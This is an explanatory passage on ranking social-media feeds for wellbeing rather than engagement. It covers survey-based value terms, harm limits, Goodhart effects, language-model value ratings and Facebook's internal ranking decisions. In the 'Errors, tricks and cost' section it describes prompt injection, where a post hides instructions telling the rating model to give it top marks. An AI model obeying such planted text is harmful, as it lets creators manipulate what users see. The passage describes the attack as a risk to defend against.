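Companies train a model to predict survey answers, just as they do for likes, so the ranker can use the predictions for users who never saw the question. Designers can also have a language model score posts for the values they express, which requires no survey answers.

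Some outcomes take too long to measure this way, so designers look for an early signal to use instead. Pinterest's engineers did this when they rewarded behaviour that tended to precede a lasting return to the app. An early signal is only safe to optimise if changing the signal also changes the outcome. Suppose teenagers who close an app before midnight sleep better. A company could improve that signal by locking its app at midnight, but if the teenagers switched to another app, they would sleep no better.

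### Adding value to the score

The simplest way to use a predicted survey answer is to add it to the ranking score:

**score = engagement score + λ × predicted value**

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much predicted value counts. In the first worked example, posts A and B had engagement scores of 1.10 and 1.45. Suppose a model predicts a 0.70 chance that this user would call post A worth their time, and a 0.30 chance for post B.

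| λ | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.45 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.10 + 0.35 = 1.45 | 1.45 + 0.15 = 1.60 | B |
| 0.875 | 1.7125 | 1.7125 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.10 + 0.70 = 1.80 | 1.45 + 0.30 = 1.75 | A |
| 2 | 1.10 + 1.40 = 2.50 | 1.45 + 0.60 = 2.05 | A |

Post B leads by 0.35 on engagement and trails by 0.40 on value, so post A overtakes it once λ exceeds 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. A like is worth 1 point in this example, so at λ = 0.875 the designers value one certain "yes, that was worth my time" slightly less than one certain like.

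Real models can rarely separate two posts so clearly. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the survey answers. If half of all posts get a "yes" and the predictions are right on average, the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which puts about two-thirds of them between 0.4 and 0.6. If posts A and B differed by 0.1 instead of 0.4, post A would come first only if λ exceeded 3.5. A weight that looks large can therefore change the feed very little.

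Weak predictions can be useful when a system chooses among thousands of posts. If the predictions follow a bell curve, keeping only the 2% of posts with the highest predicted value raises the share that users call worth their time from 50% to about 74%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because no company ranks by predicted value alone.

Designers can also add the survey answers earlier, during training, as Li and colleagues do. Their model learns by reducing a total penalty:

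**total penalty = behaviour penalty + λ₁ × survey penalty + λ₂ × alignment penalty**

The behaviour penalty is high when the model ranks two videos in the opposite order to the one suggested by clicks, watch time and similar signals. The survey penalty works the same way for pairs in which a user was more satisfied with one video than the other, but it trains only a separate part of the model, so that the behavioural data doesn't overwhelm the few survey answers. The alignment penalty pulls the main ranking towards the order that the survey answers support. This makes better use of scarce answers, but it also makes the trade-off harder to see, because λ₁ and λ₂ don't show how many minutes of viewing the company would give up for a satisfied user.

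*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from Kuaishou, describes an attempt to make rankings better reflect users' satisfaction without more surveys. Behavioural signals often disagree, as when people watch a video to the end but don't like or share it. The model estimates how uncertain each score is, and training gives more weight to pairs of videos with high uncertainty, which tend to be those with conflicting signals. The resulting rankings matched questionnaire answers more closely.

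### Setting a limit on harm

The second approach leaves the engagement score alone and restricts what the system may do to raise it:

**maximise total engagement, while average estimated harm stays at or below a limit**

Suppose harm is the predicted chance that the user will later regret seeing a post, say 0.05 for posts like A and 0.20 for posts like B. The feed has ten places, and average harm may not exceed 0.10. The system picks three posts like B and seven like A, which gives an average of 0.095, because a fourth post like B would raise it to 0.11. Total engagement is 12.05, compared with 14.5 for ten posts like B.

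Each time the limit makes the system swap a post like B for one like A, the feed loses 0.35 points of engagement and 0.15 units of estimated harm, or about 2.3 points per unit of harm. A designer could instead subtract harm from the score at that rate, but the two methods give different results when posts become more engaging. If creators raise the engagement of posts like B from 1.45 to 3.0 with no change in harm, subtracting harm leaves those posts with a score of about 2.5 and posts like A with about 1.0, so posts like B fill the feed. Under the limit, they still get only three places. A limit therefore suits harms that no amount of entertainment should offset, provided the company can estimate them reasonably well.

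An average can hide harm to a few people. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that targeted the 5% of users most exposed to "unhealthy" content, instead of the average user. Designers could likewise apply a limit to each person's feed rather than to the average.

When no available item meets the limit, the system should recommend nothing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) tests this idea on simulated travellers, using two criteria for when a system should recommend something and when it should abstain. The researchers used a simulation because nobody can observe what a real traveller would have experienced without the recommendation.

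### Who should choose λ

A company could try several values of λ and keep the one that brings the most people back, but predicted value would then matter only insofar as it improved retention. Even finding that λ is difficult. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies can test only a small share of the possible weights, and estimates from ordinary usage data are biased because users differ in ways the data don't show.

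Users could set λ themselves with a slider, but few would. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Whoever chooses the default λ therefore chooses it for most people.

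The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that platforms offer adults at least one feed designed for long-term value and give minors such a feed by default. If a platform doesn't know what has long-term value for minors, it should use a feed without personalisation. Outside the United States, where constitutional limits are looser, the institute would make the long-term value feed the default for everyone. It lets companies design these feeds, and so choose λ.

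A platform could also let a group of affected people decide. Stray and colleagues (2021) describe a volunteer food delivery service where drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences. To match deliveries, the service used each model to rank the options and combined the rankings with a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher it is ranked. The new system distributed food better, and people thought it was fairer. Similarly, a platform could ask a random sample of users to compare feeds built with different values of λ, after giving them time to think about how they use the app. This seems a better way to set the default than a retention test, because people can consider what they would rather be doing.

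Regulators could also set or limit the weights themselves, but they would have to specify exactly what should change. One court has already found proposed algorithm changes too vague to order. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests a more modest legal requirement, that companies disclose whether each weight falls in the top quarter, the bottom quarter or the middle half of the weights they use. Outsiders could then at least see whether predicted value is among the more heavily weighted terms.

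### What happened when companies tried

Cunningham and colleagues collected the first five results below, several of them from leaked Facebook documents. The last comes from Li and colleagues.

| Change | Effect on use | Effect on people or content |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, but higher than in a comparison group after three months | |
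| Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month, overall activity lower after two years | |
| Facebook ranked by "meaningful social interactions" (2018) | | 0.5% more people reported the highest satisfaction; no difference in general wellbeing |
| Facebook added "worth your time" predictions for political posts (2020) | | Views of misinformation down 12% in a 15-day test |
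| Instagram hid like counts | | Reports of negative social comparison down 2%; no effect on general wellbeing |
| Kuaishou trained its ranking on satisfaction surveys (2026) | Time in the app up 0.34% to 0.40% | "Satisfied" up 0.5% to 0.9%, "dissatisfied" down 0.7% to 1.1% |

The early results later reversed in the first two trials, as they did in Facebook's year-long test of notifications. A company that decided after a month would have chosen the ranking that people eventually used less.

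Kuaishou's trial lasted seven days and covered 5.1% of traffic. Satisfaction and use both rose, which is encouraging, but the survey covered only single videos. It appeared during the video, after at least seven seconds or half the running time, so people who swiped away at once never saw it. The trial can't show whether users were later glad to have spent more time in the app.

Facebook Reels has moved in the same direction. Meta asks users "How well does this video match your interests?" and they answer on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reports that, according to Meta, recommendations matched people's true interests only 48.3% of the time before the surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the new model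 increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. Better matching is probably good for most users, but a video about dieting can match a vulnerable teenager's interests and still harm them.

Published trials probably make adding wellbeing to the objective look easier than it is. Companies tend to launch the changes that do well in testing, and their engineers write about what they launched. A change that improved people's sleep but reduced viewing time by 5% would be less likely to appear in an engineering blog.

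### The sleep reminders

The wellbeing campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, whose effect the recommender's learning reversed, consisted of sleep reminders. In spring 2022, the Chinese platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the system added a constant to the score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m.:

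**score = usual score + *b***

The platform did not tell the researchers how large *b* was. The boost made a reminder more likely to appear, and the system stopped applying the boost once a user had received one. About 18% of the treated users got at least one reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign week, late-night use among treated users rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

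The researchers think the recommender had underestimated these users' interest in celebrity videos, and related content did become more common in their feeds after the boost ended.

The formula rewarded the system for showing a particular kind of video. It had no term for whether the viewer went to bed, so it counted a viewer who watched the reminder and then forty more celebrity clips as a success. The designers could have kept responses to the reminders out of the training data, or set a limit on predicted use after 1 a.m. Either change would have brought the objective closer to the campaign's aim.

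### Few answers and slow results

Even if a platform surveys a random sample of users, the people who answer are not a random sample. One correction is to weight each answer by one divided by the probability that this kind of user responds. If tired viewers answer 1% of the time and rested viewers 4%, each tired viewer's answer counts for 100 people and each rested viewer's for 25. This works if the platform's data predict who responds, but not if the unhappiest users ignore surveys for reasons the data don't capture.

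Long studies also lose participants. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. They found no sign that the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, but a company running its own study could not count on that.

Ranking changes also have very little effect on wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect at less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, a company needs about 6,300 survey responses in each group. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. If 2% of people respond, the company would have to survey nearly 8 million users in each group to detect the smaller effect, which only the largest platforms could do.

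A narrower target than general wellbeing is often more practical. One company told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". The company can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers and measure the result, but would struggle to raise wellbeing in general. Several platforms also reported large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users.

To measure slower outcomes, the Knight-Georgetown Institute relies on its proposed year-long experiments, in which one group keeps the old design. Companies could still change that group's design if the changes were meant only to prevent direct harm, such as better protection against content about suicide. The institute wants auditors to check that the company maintains the old system, because letting it decay would make every new design look like an improvement.

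### When the measure becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This has happened to clicks and watch time, and it can happen to survey answers too.

Suppose a video's survey score is the sum of two independent quantities, its value to viewers and how much it flatters them. At first, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the survey score has a standard deviation of about 1.41. A score two standard deviations above average is about 2.83 points above it, and on average half of that, about 1.41 points, comes from the video's value to viewers.

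The platform now promotes videos with high survey scores, and creators respond with flattery because it is easier to produce than value. The standard deviation of flattery grows to 3. A video two standard deviations above average now scores 6.32, but value makes up a tenth of that, or 0.63. A company that measured only survey scores would see them more than double for its top videos and conclude that the change had worked, although the value of those videos had fallen by more than half.

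Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric may be a real example of putting wellbeing into the objective. In 2021, Stray and colleagues described it as an explicit proxy for wellbeing. It heavily weighted comments and reshares, on the theory that people benefit from talking to each other. But anger also produces comments and reshares, as it does replies on X. By 2021, Facebook had stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, according to a news report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

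Companies can slow this process by using several measures that are hard to raise in the same way, changing the survey questions periodically, and keeping one measure out of the ranking. If survey scores rise and the withheld measure doesn't, creators or the model have probably found a way to raise the scores without improving wellbeing. The withheld measure stays useful only while nobody tunes the system to improve it, and a product team whose bonus depends on it will be tempted to do so.

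### Paternalism

Some people will object that a platform has no business deciding what is good for them. An adult who wants three hours of comedy after a bad day may resent a feed that keeps offering guitar lessons. The usual reply is that the platform already steers its users, since somebody chose the current weights. No ranking is neutral, but a company still needs a reason to prefer its own idea of a good life to its users'.

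The objection is weaker when users define the value themselves. If someone tells the app she wants to stop by 11 p.m., a feed that helps her is doing what she asked. It is stronger when a company uses a survey to make its own judgement look like a popular one. Cunningham and colleagues write that companies can try different wordings until they find "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" as a survey question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may have been the right decision, but a company should defend such a decision openly.

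The case for overriding immediate wishes is much stronger for children, and adults routinely do so when they set bedtimes and limit sweets. It is harder to say whether a company that earns money from a child's attention should override that child's wishes.

### Revenue, and retention passed off as wellbeing

A feed that is better for people may earn less. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram tried a mostly chronological feed, which removed most of the engagement ranking. Over three months, average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Adding a value term reduces time spent far less, and the YouTube and Kuaishou trials suggest that the gains sometimes make up for the loss. Companies have good commercial reasons to make changes like these, and the only obstacle may be that the benefit takes longer than a quarter to appear.

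Other improvements will always cost money because they consist of people using the app less. If someone scrolls until 2 a.m. and wishes she didn't, a feed that helps her stop at midnight loses two hours of advertising, and that revenue won't return even if the experiment runs longer.

Companies can treat retention as evidence of wellbeing. Li and colleagues interpret longer app use as a sign of "sustained user value". Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. If a company keeps only the survey questions that predict retention, its measure of value will become a second measure of use. Edelman and colleagues describe the same drift across an industry, where a person's wish for connection is replaced by an engagement metric in the recommender, then by daily active users in the company's reports, and finally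 by quarterly revenue in the market.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists long-term retention among the clear signals of what users want, and would let companies report daily use as a measure of long-term value. But people also stay with a service because their friends are there, or because they can't stop using it.

The institute's better suggestion is to have outsiders survey users about regret. It cites a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly wished TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented, while far fewer said the same of YouTube or Netflix. These people use the apps, so a company that measured satisfaction by retention would have counted them as satisfied.

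## Ranking by stated values with language models

Survey answers cover very few posts, but a language model can read every post and rate it against a written description of a value or a harm. Designers can then use that rating to rank the post before anyone has clicked on it.

### From a description to a score

The designers write a prompt that contains a definition, a scale and the post. For hostility, it might ask how strongly the post expresses contempt for a group of people, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). The model returns a number, which becomes another term in the ranking score:

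**score = engagement score + Σ (weight of value × model's rating of the post)**

Suppose one post about school meals asks other parents for advice, and another calls them parasites. Each has a 0.08 chance of getting a reply, which is worth 0.4 points at X's August weight of 5. The language model rates the first post 0 for hostility and the second 5. If hostility has a weight of −0.05, the second post loses 0.25 of its 0.4 points.

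A model trained on behaviour learns about a post mainly from what people do with it, so it has little to go on when the post is new. A language model can rate a post as soon as it is published, and its rating can cover harms that the app has no button for. The definition it uses to rate posts is also in plain words, so people outside the company could read it and object to it.

The rating helps a system represent and value a harm, but it describes only the post. A designer who cares about wellbeing wants to know something else:

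**effect of a post = how this reader fares after seeing it − how the same reader would have fared without it**

A post about marathon training has the same words whether the reader is a healthy runner or someone recovering from anorexia. If the designers gave the model each reader's history, it could better guess how the post would affect them, but the designers would still have to check its guesses against what happens to people over weeks or months. In one experiment, after all, hiding toxic posts made people's anxiety and depression worse.

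### Nineteen values and a set of sliders

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed that users order by values. They took the values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of nineteen, which includes caring, tradition, achievement, pleasure and personal security. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, share a motive, and opposite values, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. The researchers chose this list because it covers the main trade-offs between values and is short enough to fit on a screen.

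The method has four steps:

1. A browser extension collects 200 or more posts from the user's For You feed on X.
2. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rates each post from 0 to 6 on all nineteen values. Its prompt contains the definitions, two examples that the researchers rated themselves, and the post's text, images and links.
3. The user moves a slider for each value, from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more).
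4. The program multiplies each rating by the matching slider setting, adds up the results and sorts the posts. If two posts tie, they stay in X's order.

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves the other sliders at 0.

| Post | Caring | Tradition | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a sick family | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 + 0.5 − 0 = **6.5** |
| A grandmother's festival recipe | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 + 3 − 0 = **5** |
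| A football result | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| A post mocking people who volunteer | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| A manager boasts about sacking staff | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 + 0 − 5 = **−5** |

The mocking post ties with the football result because the scale has no negative numbers, so GPT-4o gives a 0 both when a post contradicts a value and when the value is absent. Posts that express no values also tend to rank lower when users mostly ask for more of certain values, and the reordered feeds did express more of every value on average. Someone who likes jokes and small talk might miss those posts.

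To check the ratings, the researchers used 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.95 points from the average human rating, while a single person's were 1.07 points from the average of the others. For pleasure, novelty and achievement, individual people were slightly closer than GPT-4o.

The researchers then tested whether users could recognise a feed ranked by their values. In the first study, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then saw four pairs of unlabelled feeds made from posts in their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate varied a lot by value, from 89.7% for caring to 47.1% for avoiding upsetting other people, which was the lowest of the nineteen values.

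In the second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider correctly identified their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, and half of those guesses were right, the 61.5% figure means they recognised the feed in only about 23% of trials. Moving still more sliders did not make recognition significantly worse.

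The sliders changed the feed a great deal. Among the 47 people who could use all nineteen, the new order had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). Their settings matched their questionnaire answers only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.39, perhaps because people don't always want to read about what they value. All of this took place in a single session with US users. People could often see the effect of their choices, but nobody has tested whether they would keep using such a feed or be better off with it.

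### A larger library

Some people can't find what they want in a list of nineteen values. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) combined six existing lists, three from psychology and three about online platforms, into a set of 145 values. They removed any that a model could not identify in a single post, such as "diversity of content", which left 111. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, leaving 78.

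Alexandria, also a browser extension for X, uses the smaller model GPT-4o-mini to rate each post 0, 1 or 2 on the values the user chose. It reorders about 70 posts at a time, which takes five to ten seconds. On a sample of twelve values, it agreed with human raters 81.2% of the time about whether a value was present.

Ten of the twelve people the researchers interviewed preferred the full library to the single list they had tried first. In a larger study, 257 people used either the full library or one of the six lists. Those with the library ranked almost half of its values up or down, and their choices varied widely. The average weight on "equality" was 0.50 among people with the single list that included it, but 0.07 among those with the library, who may have used more specific values such as "tolerance" instead. People with only one list often named values they wanted but that their list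 lacked, and the library contained about two-thirds of these. The library had no matching values for the people who wanted posts about getting rich or about being queer.

Values like diversity had to be removed because the model scores one post at a time, and diversity depends on the mix of posts. Harm can also depend on the mix, since forty diet videos in a row may be harmful even if one is not. A system that scores posts separately would need another rule for the feed as a whole.

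### Asking in plain language

A user could also simply write down what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a term for such requests to the usual weighted sum. (Micah Carroll also led the work on penalising preference shifts.)

**score = usual score + *w* × predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request**

Predicting satisfaction the obvious way, by asking a language model about every item, takes far too much computation. The researchers used MovieLens, a public dataset with about 87,000 films, so one request would need that many model calls. On a large platform it could need billions.

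CTRL-Rec does the computationally intensive part in advance. One language model wrote varied requests that MovieLens users might make, and another judged how well randomly chosen films matched them, which produced 220,000 examples. The researchers then trained two smaller models to imitate these judgements. One turns a request into a vector, the other turns a film into a vector, and the system matches them as X's Phoenix matches users with posts. Real vectors are much longer, but if a request became (0.9, 0.1), a film at (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a film at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.18.

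The system can store the film vectors, so each new request needs only one vector calculation and some fast multiplication. This lets it search the whole catalogue, while the value sliders and Alexandria can only reorder posts that X has already selected.

The results are good but uneven. When asked for films with a green ogre, CTRL-Rec listed two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. In a simulation, a language model wrote requests to make one person's recommendations resemble another's. Ordinary filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap between the two sets of recommendations, and adding CTRL-Rec closed roughly 30% to 45% of the remaining gap.

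Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight with CTRL-Rec added. On seven-point scales, they rated their control at 5.4 with CTRL-Rec and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction at 5.7 with it and 4.9 without. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with CTRL-Rec and 14% without, but the difference was not significant. One participant liked being able to describe a "vibe" that fitted no genre.

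The sample was tiny and consisted of film enthusiasts, and the language models had probably learned about most of the films in training. The study also set *w* at 0.995, which apparently left very little weight for the usual engagement score. A company can therefore learn little from it about how to balance the two, although balancing them is one of the method's main purposes. A social network would also have to process a constant stream of new posts, while a film's description hardly changes.

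### Reordering live feeds

Researchers can also use language-model ratings to find out how a type of post affects people. They use the ratings to identify those posts, then randomly assign people to see more or fewer of them and compare the results.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile. They made up about a third of the political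 posts participants saw, and 10.6% of all posts.

For the first three days, the browser extension did not change anyone's feed. For the next seven days, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added hostile posts from their own political side for others. Two control groups kept their normal feeds. The table shows how each group differed from its control group, with feelings measured on scales of 0 to 100.

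| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, a day after the end | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The researchers equate the changes in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The changes in mood did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief. Neither group significantly changed how long they used X or how often they liked and reposted.

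This is better evidence about consequences than any rating of a post, because it compares people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't. But it is an average over many posts and readers, so it can't show how one hostile post affected one person. It also covers only one week, and only Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of politics there.

The five alternative feeds in Stray and colleagues' Prosocial Ranking Challenge also relied on language-model classifiers. Together they reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own.

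Only two of the five had a significant effect on their own. Adding news from a range of reliable sources reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, but did not improve people's knowledge of the news. Promoting constructive posts while pushing down insults and outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, and neither did replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value. The study was too small to show that any of the five worked better than the others.

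The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform would get larger effects than the team's extension did, because it could also change feeds on phones and creators would have a reason to write differently. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to sound constructive without being so.

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers can now run such experiments there without a browser extension. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a field experiment there gave people a more accurate picture of what others consider normal, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

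### Recommenders that work for the user

All these systems still depend on a platform's feed or catalogue. *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should eventually have their own recommenders. It objects to today's systems on four grounds, which build on one another.

Today's recommenders learn what items are like and what people want by watching behaviour, so they need mass surveillance. Only a very large platform can watch enough behaviour, and its better recommendations attract more users, which concentrates power in a few companies. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people would choose with better information and more self-control. People can't easily inspect or correct the system, so they lose some of their ability to direct their own attention.

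A language model can rank posts using their text and the preferences a person states, so it doesn't need records of how millions of others behaved. A small organisation, or eventually a person with a good computer, could therefore run a recommender without owning a platform. The recommender would keep a record of what it had already shown and a description of the user's preferences, which the user could read and correct. An agent (a language model that can use software and carry out several steps by itself) could combine posts from several social networks, blogs and mailing lists into one feed.

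Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls such agents "attention guardians". They have an advantage over purely chronological feeds, which also avoid behavioural prediction but leave people to do all the sorting. They also have no advertising to sell, at least if the user pays for them.

The argument is strongest on surveillance. It is weaker on power, because somebody has to supply the language model and a few companies make the best ones. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues reply that developers can already use open models, smaller models can learn from larger ones, and computing keeps getting cheaper. A bigger problem is access to posts. Lazar expects the major platforms to stop agents from browsing on a user's behalf, and sees more promise in networks built on open protocols. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source recommendation software for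 Bluesky and related apps.

Even the gain in privacy depends on who runs the agent. Someone who tells an agent that they are lonely, trying to drink less and doubting their religion may reveal more in one conversation than in a month of clicks. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the user has to trust that company with that information. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that existing firms could add language models to their current systems and keep collecting everything.

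### Errors, tricks and cost

At Alexandria's 81.2% accuracy, most posts flagged for a rare value or harm could be false positives. Suppose 50 posts in 1,000 express a certain harm, and the model is right 81% of the time whether or not a post expresses it. It would correctly flag about 41 of the 50 but also flag about 180 of the other 950, so about four-fifths of the flagged posts would not express that harm. These mistakes matter less if the system moves posts down a few places than if it removes them. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so a system built now would probably make fewer errors.

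A better model won't settle disagreements about what a post means. Both Alexandria and the Schwartz system treat the average human rating as the right answer, which favours the majority's reading. Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators banning members of minorities who use a slur about themselves to reclaim it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research showing that popular language models tend to reflect Western values. They say they can't easily tell whether this affected their own ratings, because no one has an objective list of the values in a post. They suggest training separate classifiers for groups who read posts differently.

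Edelman and colleagues have a more basic objection to writing values as plain text. A word such as "health" doesn't show whether someone wants to live as long as possible or to have the energy to play with their children, and a system that works from words alone can be manipulated with political slogans. They want richer models that include why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values, but they acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical. In the meantime, a recommender could ask users a follow-up question, which sliders can't do.

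People will also try to manipulate the model's ratings. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A post might contain a line telling the model to give the post the highest rating for caring, perhaps in letters too small for people to notice. Lazar and colleagues list prompt injection among four remaining technical problems, none of which they think is prohibitive. The others are finding posts without a platform's data, keeping costs down and modelling preferences reliably. Creators can also use the cruder method of phrasing an attack in compassionate language, much as they learned to write clickbait when platforms ranked by clicks.

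Rating posts for caring costs a platform less than it first appears, because the rating doesn't depend on who is reading. The platform could rate each post once and reuse the number for a million readers. Estimating a post's effect on a particular reader is much more expensive, because each pair of reader and post needs a new estimate. Companies therefore have a financial reason to judge only content, even where they could try to predict its effects.

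### Users' choices and operators' choices

Users who can choose the values that rank their feeds may choose badly. In the Alexandria study, 43% of people with the full library of values lowered the weight on "collectivism". Each of them may have had a good reason, but if millions of people lower the weight on whatever they associate with the other side, the two sides may see less of each other. Kolluri and colleagues call this a "values-based filter bubble". Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from what is typical in the population, or mixing in posts that express other values but have broad appeal. Both ideas reduce the user's control, and someone would have to choose the limit.

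Users can also satisfy harmful wishes more efficiently through plain-language requests than through clicks. The teenager with anorexia who seeks out diet videos could ask for them directly. A designer could have the language model refuse or ask what is wrong, but if it did this whenever an adult's request seemed unwise, there would be much less point in letting people ask for what they want.

Few users touch the controls they already have, so the operator's default values will probably determine what most people see. The technology works equally well for any values the operator picks, so a company that can promote caring can also promote obedience or loyalty to a government. Kolluri and colleagues ask who should maintain a shared library of values, and whether a committee should approve new entries or anyone should be able to add them.

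Chenyan Jia, who worked on the experiment with Piccardi and colleagues, told Northeastern University's news site that they "didn't remove anything" because of concerns about censorship. But pushing a post so far down that few people scroll to it has much the same effect on what they read as removing it. When the researchers asked participants afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience, 74.2% across all the groups had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that had not been made. An operator could use the same method to make people feel colder towards a political party, and most of them would probably not notice.

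## Who makes the decisions inside a company

An operator such as Meta has thousands of employees, few of whom ever work on its rankings. In New Mexico's case against the company, Arvind Narayanan testified that a recommendation algorithm works towards "goals that are set for the algorithm by the developers", according to the First Judicial District Court. "Developers" here includes both the engineer who enters a weight in a settings file and the executive who decided what the weights were for, and the two may never have met.

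### From business goal to feed

A single ranking depends on at least seven decisions. The table shows who usually makes each one at a large platform, based mainly on internal Facebook documents. Job titles differ between companies, and a chief executive can intervene in any of these decisions.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What they can know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business goal | Chief executive and senior managers | Revenue, user numbers, summaries of research | Everything below, including how much use the company will give up |
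| Team metric | Head of a product such as News Feed | How the metric has moved, and the results of any surveys | What the team's engineers try to raise |
| Training data | Machine-learning engineers | What the logs contain, and some of what they miss | Which behaviour counts as a signal (new surveys need a budget) |
| Weights | Data scientists and ranking engineers | How each setting performed in tests | The ratios between actions, usually within the team metric |
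| Launch | Product managers, or executives for large changes | A few weeks of test results | Whether to launch, and how long to test first |
| Safety limits | "Integrity" staff, who work on abuse and misinformation | Which harmful posts spread, and often why | Filters and demotions, but seldom the terms that promote the posts |
| Response to warnings | Executives, with advice from lawyers and communications staff | The warning, and what a fix might cost in engagement | Any of the earlier decisions |

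People in the middle rows mostly take the decisions in the rows above as given. A data scientist choosing between 10 and 2 for the comment weight will look for whichever raises the team's metric, and has no obvious occasion to ask whether the metric is a good one. Even small choices about data involve assumptions. PPC Land reports that when YouTube added comments to its signals, the team took care not to treat videos with comments switched off as videos that nobody engages with.

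The staff who know most about a harm often can't change what causes it. Integrity researchers may spend months tracing why a false story spread, but the executive who could change the ranking formula may see only a summary and an estimate of the cost.

### Facebook's 2018 formula

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The company responded by giving the News Feed a new target, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

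News Feed's managers chose the target in November 2017, which left data scientists little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. According to an internal note from 21 December, which Metz quotes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes and others a few extra comments to predict how many new posts people would write as a result.

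| Interaction | Points, first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

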